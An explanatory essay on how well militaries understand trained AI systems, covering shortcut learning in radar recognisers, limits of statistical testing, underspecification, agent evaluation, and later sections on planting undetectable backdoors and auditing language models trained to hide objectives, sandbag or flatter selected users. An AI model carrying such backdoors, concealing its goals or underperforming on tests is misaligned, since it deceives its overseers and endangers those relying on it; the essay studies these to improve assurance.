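# Do militaries understand the AI systems they deploy?

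## How trained systems are made and why their workings are hard to know

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise vehicles in radar and satellite images, steer drones, predict when an engine will need repair and summarise intelligence reports. Much of this software consists of trained models. A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts using data. Nobody writes the rule for turning an input into an output, and the people who build the program usually know only part of that rule. A defence ministry can therefore have complete design documents and an honest supplier, and still find nobody who can say why the program gave a particular answer.

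Older military AI was easier to understand. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission launched by the Dutch foreign ministry, describes symbolic AI as a set of logical commands that relate information to possible outputs. Engineers wrote those commands and can read them. The commission traces today's difficulties mainly to machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, and to how people work with such systems and understand them. Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly write in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that symbolic systems are generally transparent, some small trained models may be, and large ones are not.

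### From data to weights

Before training starts, people choose the data, which for an image recogniser is a set of labelled pictures. They also choose the model's structure, which is how many weights it has and how it combines them with the pixels, and a score that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels.

The computer does the rest. It begins with random weights, or with weights from an earlier model, and runs a batch of pictures through the program. It compares the answers with the labels and works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. In its simplest form the adjustment is

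new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. The computer moves every weight by one such step, takes the next batch and repeats. When the error stops falling, the engineers fix the weights and try the program on pictures that they held back.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes a modest example, a program trained to recognise ten types of vehicle in radar pictures. Training started from weights that an earlier run had fitted to ordinary photographs, and made thirty passes over a set of 3,671 radar pictures, a tenth of which served to pick the best version. Nobody told the program what a T-72 tank looks like. Training adjusted the weights only to reduce the error, so the program could learn any rule that did so.

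### A launcher and a road

An invented case shows where this leads. Suppose a military has 1,000 training pictures, half of them of missile launchers and half of other vehicles. The shape of the vehicle points to the right label in 900 of them; camouflage nets and bad angles spoil the rest. The launchers in this collection also happened to stand on roads, and the other vehicles mostly did not, so the rule "road means launcher" is right in 950. If the two cues go wrong independently of each other, the pictures divide like this:

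| | Road gives the right label | Road gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape gives the right label** | 855 | 45 |
| **Shape gives the wrong label** | 95 | 5 |

Using both cues gives the program no advantage over following the road alone. In 860 pictures the cues agree, so it makes no difference which one the program follows. In the other 140 they conflict, and the road is right 95 times and the shape 45 times. Following the road every time gives the lowest error available from these two cues, so the program learns to do that in training.

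The program scores 95% when the developers test it on new pictures from the same collection. The military then uses it in a region where launchers and other vehicles are equally likely to be on roads, and the score falls to 50%, no better than a coin toss. A program that judged by shape would still have been right nine times in ten there. An opponent who guessed that the program relied on roads to identify launchers could lower the score further by keeping launchers off them.

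A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives the usual formal version, in which a core feature has the same relation to the label in both sets of data and a spurious feature's relation changes. Here the shape is core. The road is spurious because its probability in the training pictures is 0.95 given a launcher and 0.05 given another vehicle, while in the new region both might be 0.5.

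Several rules can fit the same training pictures, so a network may learn a different rule from the one its makers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy set of pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: the object's shape, its position and the number of white pixels. A standard network learned position. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than chance once the objects were moved around. When the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, test scores can't show which of the three rules the network learned. The paper also describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new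 hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

### The same effect in military radar images

For more than 25 years, the main benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar has been MSTAR, a public collection from two US defence research agencies with images of ten military vehicles. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on it. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle and the rest of the middle of every image, and trained a new network on the remaining frame of bare ground, sixteen pixels wide. That network still identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3% of cases, where guessing would give 10%.

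This proves that the ground alone is enough to identify most vehicles. It does not quite prove that the 99.1% network relied on the ground, since Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of picture, and one that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings reached 98.5%. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence on that point. Li, Yang and colleagues took eight networks trained on whole pictures and divided the credit for correct answers between vehicle, shadow and ground. They used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a region adds to the result over every combination of the other regions. The ground received between 27% and 50% of the credit, and the network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, relied on the ground most.

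*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a controlled experiment similar to the launcher case. The experimenters used eight of the MSTAR vehicle types and gave each type its own pattern of background noise, without altering the vehicles. Their classifier scored 99.86% on pictures with the planted noise and 82.18% on pictures without it. The drop is smaller than in the invented example, so this classifier must also have learned a good deal about the vehicles.

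A real change of place reduces accuracy far more. On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-back pictures from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new scenes. When Shaya removed most of the ground from the training and test pictures, the score on new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had been misleading the network, but removing it recovered only eight of the 74 percentage points lost, so other differences between the scenes account for most of the loss. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) offers a way to correct reliance on backgrounds, but cautions that a model corrected this way may be no more robust to other kinds of change.

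Shaya's last experiment tested the effect of gaps in the training set. The set showed some vehicle types from only one radar angle and the others from the test angle as well. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network named the incompletely covered types correctly 9% of the time and labeled 89.5% of their pictures as one of the types it had seen at the test angle. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, which goes a little beyond the evidence, since the experiment only counted labels and the network had no "unknown" label to give. The errors are still a practical danger. The same network was right 69% of the time on the well-covered types, and an analyst who saw only those results would have thought it fairly competent at that angle.

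### Secrecy, expertise and the model itself

Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell how a system gets from input to output. It has several causes, and a military can address some of them.

One cause is that a supplier may treat its training data, weights and test results as trade secrets. A contract can solve this. Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, want procurement officers to secure clauses on performance and data rights, so that a military can update and inspect the models it buys (*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*). In the launcher case, the right to see the training pictures would be more useful than the right to see the weights, because an analyst looking through 500 pictures of launchers might well notice the roads. Government secrecy is another cause. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass,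 Darkly*, expects military AI to remain highly classified, which keeps outside evaluators away whatever the supplier has agreed to.

Another cause is the user's lack of expertise, which Wood and Rebera, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, call technical illiteracy. A course can correct much of this. An operator can learn that a recogniser cannot report a vehicle that is not on its list, and that the origin of the training pictures matters. But a course can only teach so much, because the models are large and may change often. The networks that Li and colleagues examined had between 300,000 and 28 million weights, and large language models have many billions. Wood and Rebera add that suppliers may retrain a model every few weeks, so a new version arrives before anyone has finished reviewing the old one.

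Neither a contract nor a course removes the opacity of the model itself. If the ministry's best engineer had all of the launcher classifier's code and weights, the weights would still be a long list of numbers, none labelled "road". Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, treat what a model has learned as a separate problem from how the model works. The engineer could follow all the arithmetic for one picture and still not know that it amounts to checking for a road.

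Wood and Rebera go further, claiming that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque "in principle". Their reasons do not fully support that phrase. One is that people may not yet know the relevant mathematics, which research could change. Shaya's blanked pictures also revealed something about what a recogniser can use, without anyone reading its weights. It is safer to say that this kind of opacity reflects the present state of knowledge and that a buyer cannot negotiate it away. A military can avoid the problem by using a hand-written program or a very small model where one is adequate.

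### Reliability, explainability and interpretability

People often run together three properties that a system can have separately.

Reliability is the rate at which a system does what it should under stated conditions. The launcher classifier is 95% reliable in one region and 50% reliable in another, so the 95% figure is meaningful only if the region is stated. Explainability is a system's ability to give its user a reason for an output, though the reason may not match how the system produced the output. Interpretability is research that tries to work out what a model has learned by examining its internal workings, and a model is interpretable to the extent that this research succeeds on it.

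Other writers use these terms differently. Marijan associates interpretability with operators' understanding of how a model works, and explainability with a technical understanding of how it reaches its decisions. Schuster and Boge report that there are no generally agreed definitions. A tender for "explainable AI" can therefore attract bids for quite different things.

The launcher classifier can show how a system may be reliable, explainable or interpretable without being all three. Suppose the supplier adds a second program that writes a sentence under each detection, such as "long tube on a heavy multi-axle chassis". The supplier built this program from descriptions of launchers, and operators like it. In the home region the system is now reliable and explainable, but the explanation is false because the classifier is responding to the road rather than the vehicle. Next, a laboratory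 studies the weights and finds a group of them that responds to roads. The classifier is now interpretable in this respect. It is still just as unreliable in the new region, although people now have a reason not to use it there. A rival classifier uses shape and scores 90% in both regions, but it produces no explanations and nobody has studied its weights. It is the better choice for the new region, which can only be discovered by testing it there.

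Real explanation methods can also give false explanations, like the sentence about the tube. Schuster and Boge point out that many of these methods work from a model's outputs, without access to its internal calculations, and that their results may reflect quirks of the method or the data. Agreement between methods is somewhat reassuring, but methods that agree can all be wrong, and researchers typically have no correct answer to check them against. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, says military AI should do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons. A fluent explanation can make a system seem to meet the second requirement when nobody has checked whether it does.

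### Three classes of system

How much there is to understand depends on what the system does. Narrow recognisers and predictors have one task and a short list of possible outputs. Browne and Bailey sort such systems by military function into image classifiers that spot targets, route-finders for robotic vehicles, predictors of maintenance failures, and recommenders for commanders. Project Maven, the US programme for finding objects in drone footage, falls into this narrow category. Understanding a recogniser means finding out which cues it uses and where those cues stop working. That can be hard, but the questions are definite and some of the limits are measurable. Shaya proposes that a radar system refer a picture to an analyst whenever the viewing angle is far from that of the nearest training example. This check needs only the viewing angle, which the operators already have.

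General language models, which staff officers use as assistants, learn by the same loop of error and adjustment. They are first scored on how well they predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and further training then pushes their answers towards ones that people rate highly. They have no fixed list of possible outputs. An officer may ask about a bridge, a treaty or an enemy's intentions, and rewording the question may change the answer. Browne and Bailey single out hallucination, the production of plausible but false information. Nobody has a measure as convenient as radar angle for how far a question in ordinary language is from the training data. A language model will also explain its answers on request, but it produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, so explainability in this loose sense shows little about how the model works.

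An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. Wood and Rebera's argument about autonomy is relevant to agents, although their example is a weapon. They imagine an opaque recogniser that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the recogniser only advises, a human looks at the footage, sees no weapon and stops there. If the same recogniser is part of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, perhaps beyond radio range, nobody can catch the error before the weapon fires. A software agent can similarly reach a wrong conclusion in one step and act on it in the next without anyone checking it. Understanding an agent therefore requires knowing something about whole sequences of behaviour. The list of tools and permissions is still easy to read because people write it by hand, and it limits the damage the agent can do whatever its weights contain.

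### Who has to know what

A military is many people, and each of them has a different decision to make. For the launcher classifier the needs look roughly like this:

| Person | Decision | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to change before release | Which cue the weights respond to, and which pictures produced that response |
| Tester | Whether the evidence covers the intended use | Where the training pictures came from, and how the program scores in unlike places |
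| Legal reviewer | Whether the state may lawfully field the system | How often it takes a civilian lorry for a launcher, and what happens next when it does |
| Commander | Whether to use it in this operation | Whether the terrain here resembles the terrain of the tests |
| Operator | Whether to act on this detection | Which detections deserve suspicion, and what else to check |

Schuster and Boge describe the trade-off behind these differences. The most faithful account of a model is a complete description of it, which no one can take in, and every simplification loses something. An engineer hunting for a fault needs a more faithful account, while a user deciding whether to trust one output is generally better off with a simpler one. Marijan asks whether a commander must understand how each node of a system connects to the others. If engineers and users need different accounts, a commander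 doesn't need that detail but does depend on what developers and testers have learned. For example, "Do not use where launchers leave the roads" is a simple instruction, but no one can write it until a developer or tester has discovered that the system relies on roads to identify launchers.

Legal reviewers are likely to work with a coarser measure. *AI, the Box, and the Black*, an essay from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, predicts that states will treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and tie the required level to a system's function and the consequences of its failure. It adds that if trustworthiness can be measured, states may need to set thresholds that testers can apply. The launcher classifier would have met a 90% threshold in conditions like those it was trained in, and a commander told only that it had passed would have had no reason to ask about roads.

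## What testing can prove about a system nobody can read

A tester who cannot read a model's weights can still run the model, count its mistakes and estimate how often it will make them under the same conditions. But establishing that a failure rate is low takes a great many trials, and past trials are a guide to future ones only under certain conditions.

### Three divided by the number of trials

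Suppose a recogniser has an unknown probability p of failing on any one picture, and testers try it on n pictures without a single failure. If the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

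For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can put the failure rate below 1%, but putting it below one in a million takes about three million. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the 1% claim would then take about 474 trials. Shaya trained a recogniser on a collection of 3,671 radar pictures. If a system made no errors on a test set of that size, testers could put its failure rate below about 0.08%. To put it below one in a million, they would need more than 800 such sets, all without an error.

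The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have produced so clean a run less than 5% of the time. People easily misread it as the chance that a system that passes is good enough. If a hundred suppliers each submit a recogniser that fails slightly more than 1% of the time, about five will pass a 300-picture test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, correct another mistake, treating three as a reasonable ceiling on the number of failures in a future series of trials. The limit applies to the long-run average. If the true rate were exactly 3/n, the next n trials would produce more than three failures about 35% of the time.

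### Very low failure rates

For many military uses a limit of 1% is good enough, and 300 trials are feasible. Aviation requires far greater reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would expect to wait 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

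Butler and Finelli also checked whether debugging could reduce the testing needed. In this approach, engineers find a fault, repair it, measure how fast the program is improving and project the trend forward. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

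Butler and Finelli work out one exception, then set it aside because it does not describe the flight controls they had in mind. If a program receives only one input a month in service, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A picture recogniser is closer to this case than a flight controller, since a computer can process stored pictures far faster than a drone collects them. But a military is unlikely to have three million independent pictures of launchers, taken where it expects to fight, each with the right answer attached. Butler and Finelli also note that checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than running the program.

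They disliked both of the options they saw, which were to lower the requirement to a level that tests can confirm or to stop trying to establish it by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

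### When past trials are a guide to future ones

Software does not fail by wearing out. Butler and Finelli explain that a program is either right or wrong for a given input, and that the randomness comes from the surroundings that supply the inputs. This is why the launcher classifier's failure rate depended on the region. The 3/n limit assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions resemble those of use, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for a trained model facing an opponent.

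Test images of the same objects are not independent trials. Three hundred frames from a drone circling ten launchers amount to little more than ten trials, and ten trials without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 26% (by the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so few trials). Errors in use are not independent either, because every copy of a model has the same weights. A camouflage pattern that causes an error in one drone will cause it across the whole fleet. A measured error rate of 1% could therefore mean that errors are spread evenly, or that the fleet works well for 99 days and is wrong about everything on the hundredth. The test result would be the same in both cases, although the risks for a commander are very different.

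An opponent can deliberately cause distribution shift, in which the conditions of use differ from those of testing. For example, a recogniser might fail on launchers under one particular pattern of netting, which appears in one test picture in 10,000. A random sample of 300 pictures would have a 97% chance of containing no example, and the testers would correctly report an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. If an opponent then discovered the pattern and put it on every launcher, the recogniser would miss all of them. Random testing estimates how often the system fails under test conditions, but an opponent needs only one condition that causes failure and that he can reproduce. Testers can look for such conditions by trying to break the system on purpose. This is well worth doing, but it produces a list of faults and no failure rate, because the attempts are not a random sample.

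Wood and Rebera describe suppliers who may retrain a model every few weeks, which would break the assumption that the system stays the same. Strictly, each new version sets n back to zero. Testers can easily run the old 300 pictures through the new version, but if the supplier keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the pictures are no longer a fair sample. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure probability varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes even more testing.

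### Equal scores, different models

Retraining can change the rule a model has learned without changing its test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. They distinguish this from the launcher problem, where the road was the better cue, so every program trained on those pictures should share the defect. Under underspecification, the data don't favor one cue over another, so something arbitrary determines which one the model uses.

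A small change to the launcher example shows how. Let shape and road agree in every training picture. Each cue counts as +1 when it points to a launcher and −1 when it doesn't, and the program answers "launcher" when this score is positive:

score = a × shape + b × road

When the cues agree, the score equals (a + b) × shape, so only the sum of the two weights matters. A program with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 gives the same answers as one with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, on the training pictures and on any held-back pictures from the same collection. When the cues disagree, the score is (a − b) × shape, and the two programs always give opposite answers. Training cannot determine which cue gets more weight, because the cues always match in the training pictures. Each training step therefore changes a and b by the same amount and leaves the difference between them at its random starting value.

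D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained each system repeatedly, varying only details that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. The resulting models scored similarly on ordinary held-back data. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, and found evidence of underspecification in every field. Some models handled a given stress better than others, although their ordinary scores had not distinguished them.

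A military tester could use any of the three kinds of stress test on an image recogniser. In the first, the tester splits the test pictures into groups, such as day and night, and compares the scores. In the second, the tester collects pictures in a different way, for instance with another sensor. In the third and most targeted, the tester changes only one thing in a picture, such as moving the launcher off the road, and checks whether the answer changes.

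Test results apply only to the particular set of weights that was tested. If a supplier repeats the training with the same code and data but a new seed, the military has a new model to test. Several models may share the top score, and D'Amour and colleagues found signs that choosing one with more reliable behaviour need not reduce accuracy. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by training as many differing models as will fit the data under set constraints, and taking their number as a sign of how far the solution is from unique. A buyer could ask for five versions of a recogniser and see where they disagree, without reading any weights. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all five may have learned the same shortcut, and stress tests cover only the differences that somebody thought to try.

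### A backdoor that tests cannot find

The failures described so far are accidents, but a dishonest supplier could plant one deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a client who pays such a supplier to train a classifier. The supplier keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can alter any input very slightly to make the classifier give whatever answer they want. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the doctored classifier from an honestly trained one. In computer science, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

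Their method works on any model if the inspector can only submit inputs and look at outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to sign updates. Anyone can check a signature, but only the company, which holds a secret key, can produce one. The supplier adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. An ordinary picture contains no valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally. To make a launcher pass for a lorry, the supplier changes the picture slightly so that it contains a valid signature, and the check then overrides the classifier. Anyone who found such a picture without the key would have forged a signature. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that these one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies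 on them.

Three million clean trials would still bound the rate of accidental failures under the 3/n limit, but they would give no information about whether the signature check was present.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered an inspector who has everything, including the weights and the training data. Their proof for this case covers a much smaller class of models, networks with a single hidden layer in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. The supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look like ordinary noise but contain a hidden direction that serves as the key. In the main version, adding the key to an input flips the sign of every feature the network computes, which flips the answer. To spot the tampering, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems, which are so hard that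 cryptographers rely on them for protection against quantum computers. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network assumes that a different problem is hard.

The theorem shows what a malicious trainer can do, but it is no evidence that any given supplier has done it or that ordinary models are full of undetectable backdoors. The stronger result does not extend to the deep networks in most recognisers and language models, where training goes on to change all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. Their signature method does apply to deep networks, but they did not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights. Triggering a backdoor would also be harder on a battlefield, because the proofs let the attacker adjust the exact numbers that reach the classifier.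 A soldier with a paintbrush has much less control than that over what a drone's camera records, though someone who can feed in files or text has more control than the soldier.

A client may be able to disarm a backdoor it cannot detect. It could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the training as agreed. This works when the client is renting computing power, but much less well when it is buying expertise. The client could also add random noise to every input, which drowns out a small alteration if the client knows roughly how small it is. Extra training is less dependable, because the signature backdoor can survive any amount of it.

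Many backdoors in the research literature enter a model through poisoned training data, in which the attacker has chosen the labels for examples containing a trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a backdoor installed only through such labels cannot be cryptographically protected. If training can learn the hidden rule from labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails too. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. However, the defender must already have examples of the trigger, and a military that has never seen the trigger has none. The proof covers only how to reconstruct a backdoor, so how to detect one remains a question for experiment.

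Goldwasser and colleagues advise assuming that the risk is present when the supplier is untrusted. Even with a good test report, the buyer still needs to know who trained the model, on what data and under whose supervision.

### From single answers to long tasks

An agent takes many steps, and small error rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a task succeed is

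0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time. To complete the whole task 99% of the time, it would need to be 99.98% reliable at each step, and by the 3/n rule testers would need about 15,000 steps without a failure to show that. Testing whole tasks instead would take the same number of steps, because it requires 300 failure-free runs of 50 steps each.

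Real steps are not independent, so 60% is only a rough guide. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors would finish about 78% of its tasks. One that builds on an early error may produce 40 more steps that are all wrong, even though each is sensible given the one before. Testers can't tell from per-step scores which of these a particular agent resembles, so they have to run complete tasks.

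*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this affects military testing. It uses assurance cases, which consist of a claim that a system is acceptable for some use, evidence for the claim, and an argument linking the two. "The classifier is fit for use in region B" is a claim, and a 95% score in region A is evidence. The argument would have to explain why a score in A is a guide to performance in B, and no such argument exists for the launcher classifier. Richard and colleagues think agents mainly weaken this argument. Testers can run the tests properly and complete the paperwork, yet still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

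One study extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. From these practices it inferred eight assumptions about the system under test, grouped them into four clusters, and argues that AI agents weaken all eight.

| Cluster | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each | It puts together new actions as it works |
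| Specifiability | Testers can list the inputs beforehand | It chooses its own sources while running |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are known and fixed | New tools and subagents can join after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour under the same software version |
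| Stability | The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Parts behave in combination as they did alone | Agents pass one another free text that no specification covers |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Speed and delegation cut into both |

One of their invented scenarios illustrates the problem with classes of behaviour. An agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to another support area, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who puts both under "reassign a unit" and samples one may pick the harmless move and never see the dangerous one. They can support their point about composability with a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. Malicious attempts on either of two language models alone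 succeeded less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who combined the models got unsafe output 43% of the time.

Richard and colleagues set out ten narrower claims about agents that an assurance case might still support, covering every cluster except supervisability. A military might show that an agent is dependable in one defined role under stated conditions, though not that it is dependable in general. It might show that testers can recognise a bad plan from the record of the agent's steps, even when the final answer looks acceptable. It could run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and report how widely the results vary. It could also show that a separate program checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect. The remaining claims concern tracing and correcting changes in behaviour, and following errors through a team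 of agents.

These claims depend on methods that are still immature. Some researchers, for example, use a second language model to judge an agent's record. Richard and colleagues report that rewriting the agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions can raise such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Many of the other methods exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The review also has limits. It infers most of the problems that agents pose for existing tests from the agents' properties rather than from trials, and it could not cover classified practice, which may be better. It understandably leaves supervisability for later, since studying that requires experiments with operators, but human oversight is one of the main assurances governments offer about these systems.

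### Limits on use, redundancy and monitoring

An engineer might answer that none of this is new. Airliners are certified without a million years of test flights, and testing any system can reveal faults but cannot prove there are none. Engineers therefore restrict how a system is used, build in backups and monitor it in service. They also try to build systems they can check. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler urge designers of life-critical computers to limit the number of interacting parts and choose designs that suit mathematical proof. Hardly any software fits that advice as poorly as trained models do, but the other methods still apply to some extent.

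Limits on use carry over best, provided somebody can check them without relying on the model. Examples are the radar angle beyond which Shaya would refer a picture to an analyst and a list of the tools an agent may call. Makers of self-driving cars define the roads, weather and speeds they vouch for, and Richard and colleagues want something similar for military agents. They admit that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance, and that people there are trying to push the system outside its limits.

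Engineers can enforce some limits with a hand-written guard, which sits between the model and the outside world and blocks forbidden actions. Because the guard is ordinary code, they can read it and sometimes prove that it works. A guard can stop a drone from striking inside a marked boundary, but it cannot enforce "strike only launchers", because it would need a recogniser to identify launchers.

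Redundancy is the weakest of the three. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on the answer, each wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more are wrong together about three times in a trillion. Failures from hardware wear can come close to being independent, but failures from design errors are less likely to be. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Trained models can also fail together because they learned from the same data. Three recognisers trained on the same launcher pictures would all rely on the road, so they would all vote for the same wrong answer. Richard and colleagues recommend buying from different suppliers, since systems built on one or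 two underlying models can all fail for the same reason. A backup that uses different evidence, such as intercepted radio signals, is more promising than another network looking at the same picture. Even then, showing that joint failures are extremely rare takes as much testing as showing that failures of the whole system are.

Monitoring after deployment can supply evidence that no earlier trial could, and Richard and colleagues want approval to expire unless new evidence supports renewing it. One technique they describe is to keep an unchanged copy of the certified agent and rerun some of the deployed agent's live work on it. Growing differences between the two show how far the deployed agent has changed. The researchers also warn that if alarm thresholds adjust automatically to recent behaviour, a slow decline may never trigger an alarm.

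How useful monitoring is depends on whether anyone discovers the system's mistakes and how much harm they do. Monitoring works well for a program that predicts engine failures, because a mechanic can open the engine, see whether the part was worn and record the answer, and an unnecessary inspection does little harm. With a recogniser that picks targets, the first sign of a mistake may be a destroyed civilian lorry. If nobody can get to the wreck to inspect it, the military may count the strike as a success.

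## Experiments that try to find out what a model has learned

Inspecting a model might reveal faults that tests miss. But if an inspector finds nothing, the model may be sound or the inspector may have missed a fault, and it is possible to tell which only by already knowing what the model has learned. So researchers train a model to behave in some unwanted way, keep the behaviour secret from the inspectors, and count how often the inspectors discover it.

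### Hidden objectives

Developers often use a program called a reward model to score a language model's answers during training, and the reward model makes mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting such mistakes, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

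According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), one of the techniques behind these successes was the sparse autoencoder. This is a second program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable idea. The teams looked at which features became active and worked back to the objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to the weights. It makes the model write the user's half of a conversation, where it may reveal things it has learned to leave out of its own answers.

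Three successes out of four are encouraging, but they come from one model with one planted objective. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and questioning the models was not enough.

People can't audit the same model twice as a fair test, because after the first time they know what it is hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained further to make it less likely to disclose that behaviour. Some of the models subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The Pentagon later had a similar worry when it objected to the values trained into Anthropic's model Claude. Other models gave only positive feedback to people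 who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. A military could test such a model for months without noticing, because none of its testers would claim to work at Anthropic.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against disclosure, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

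The way the experimenters planted the behaviour affected the results about as much as the auditor's tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against disclosure, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against disclosure. *The Model Organism Lottery* likewise found that the same planted behaviour can be easy or hard to read from a model's internals, depending on the training method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in language models for clinical use. All three internal tools helped an auditor find biases about race, but one made biases about age harder to find.

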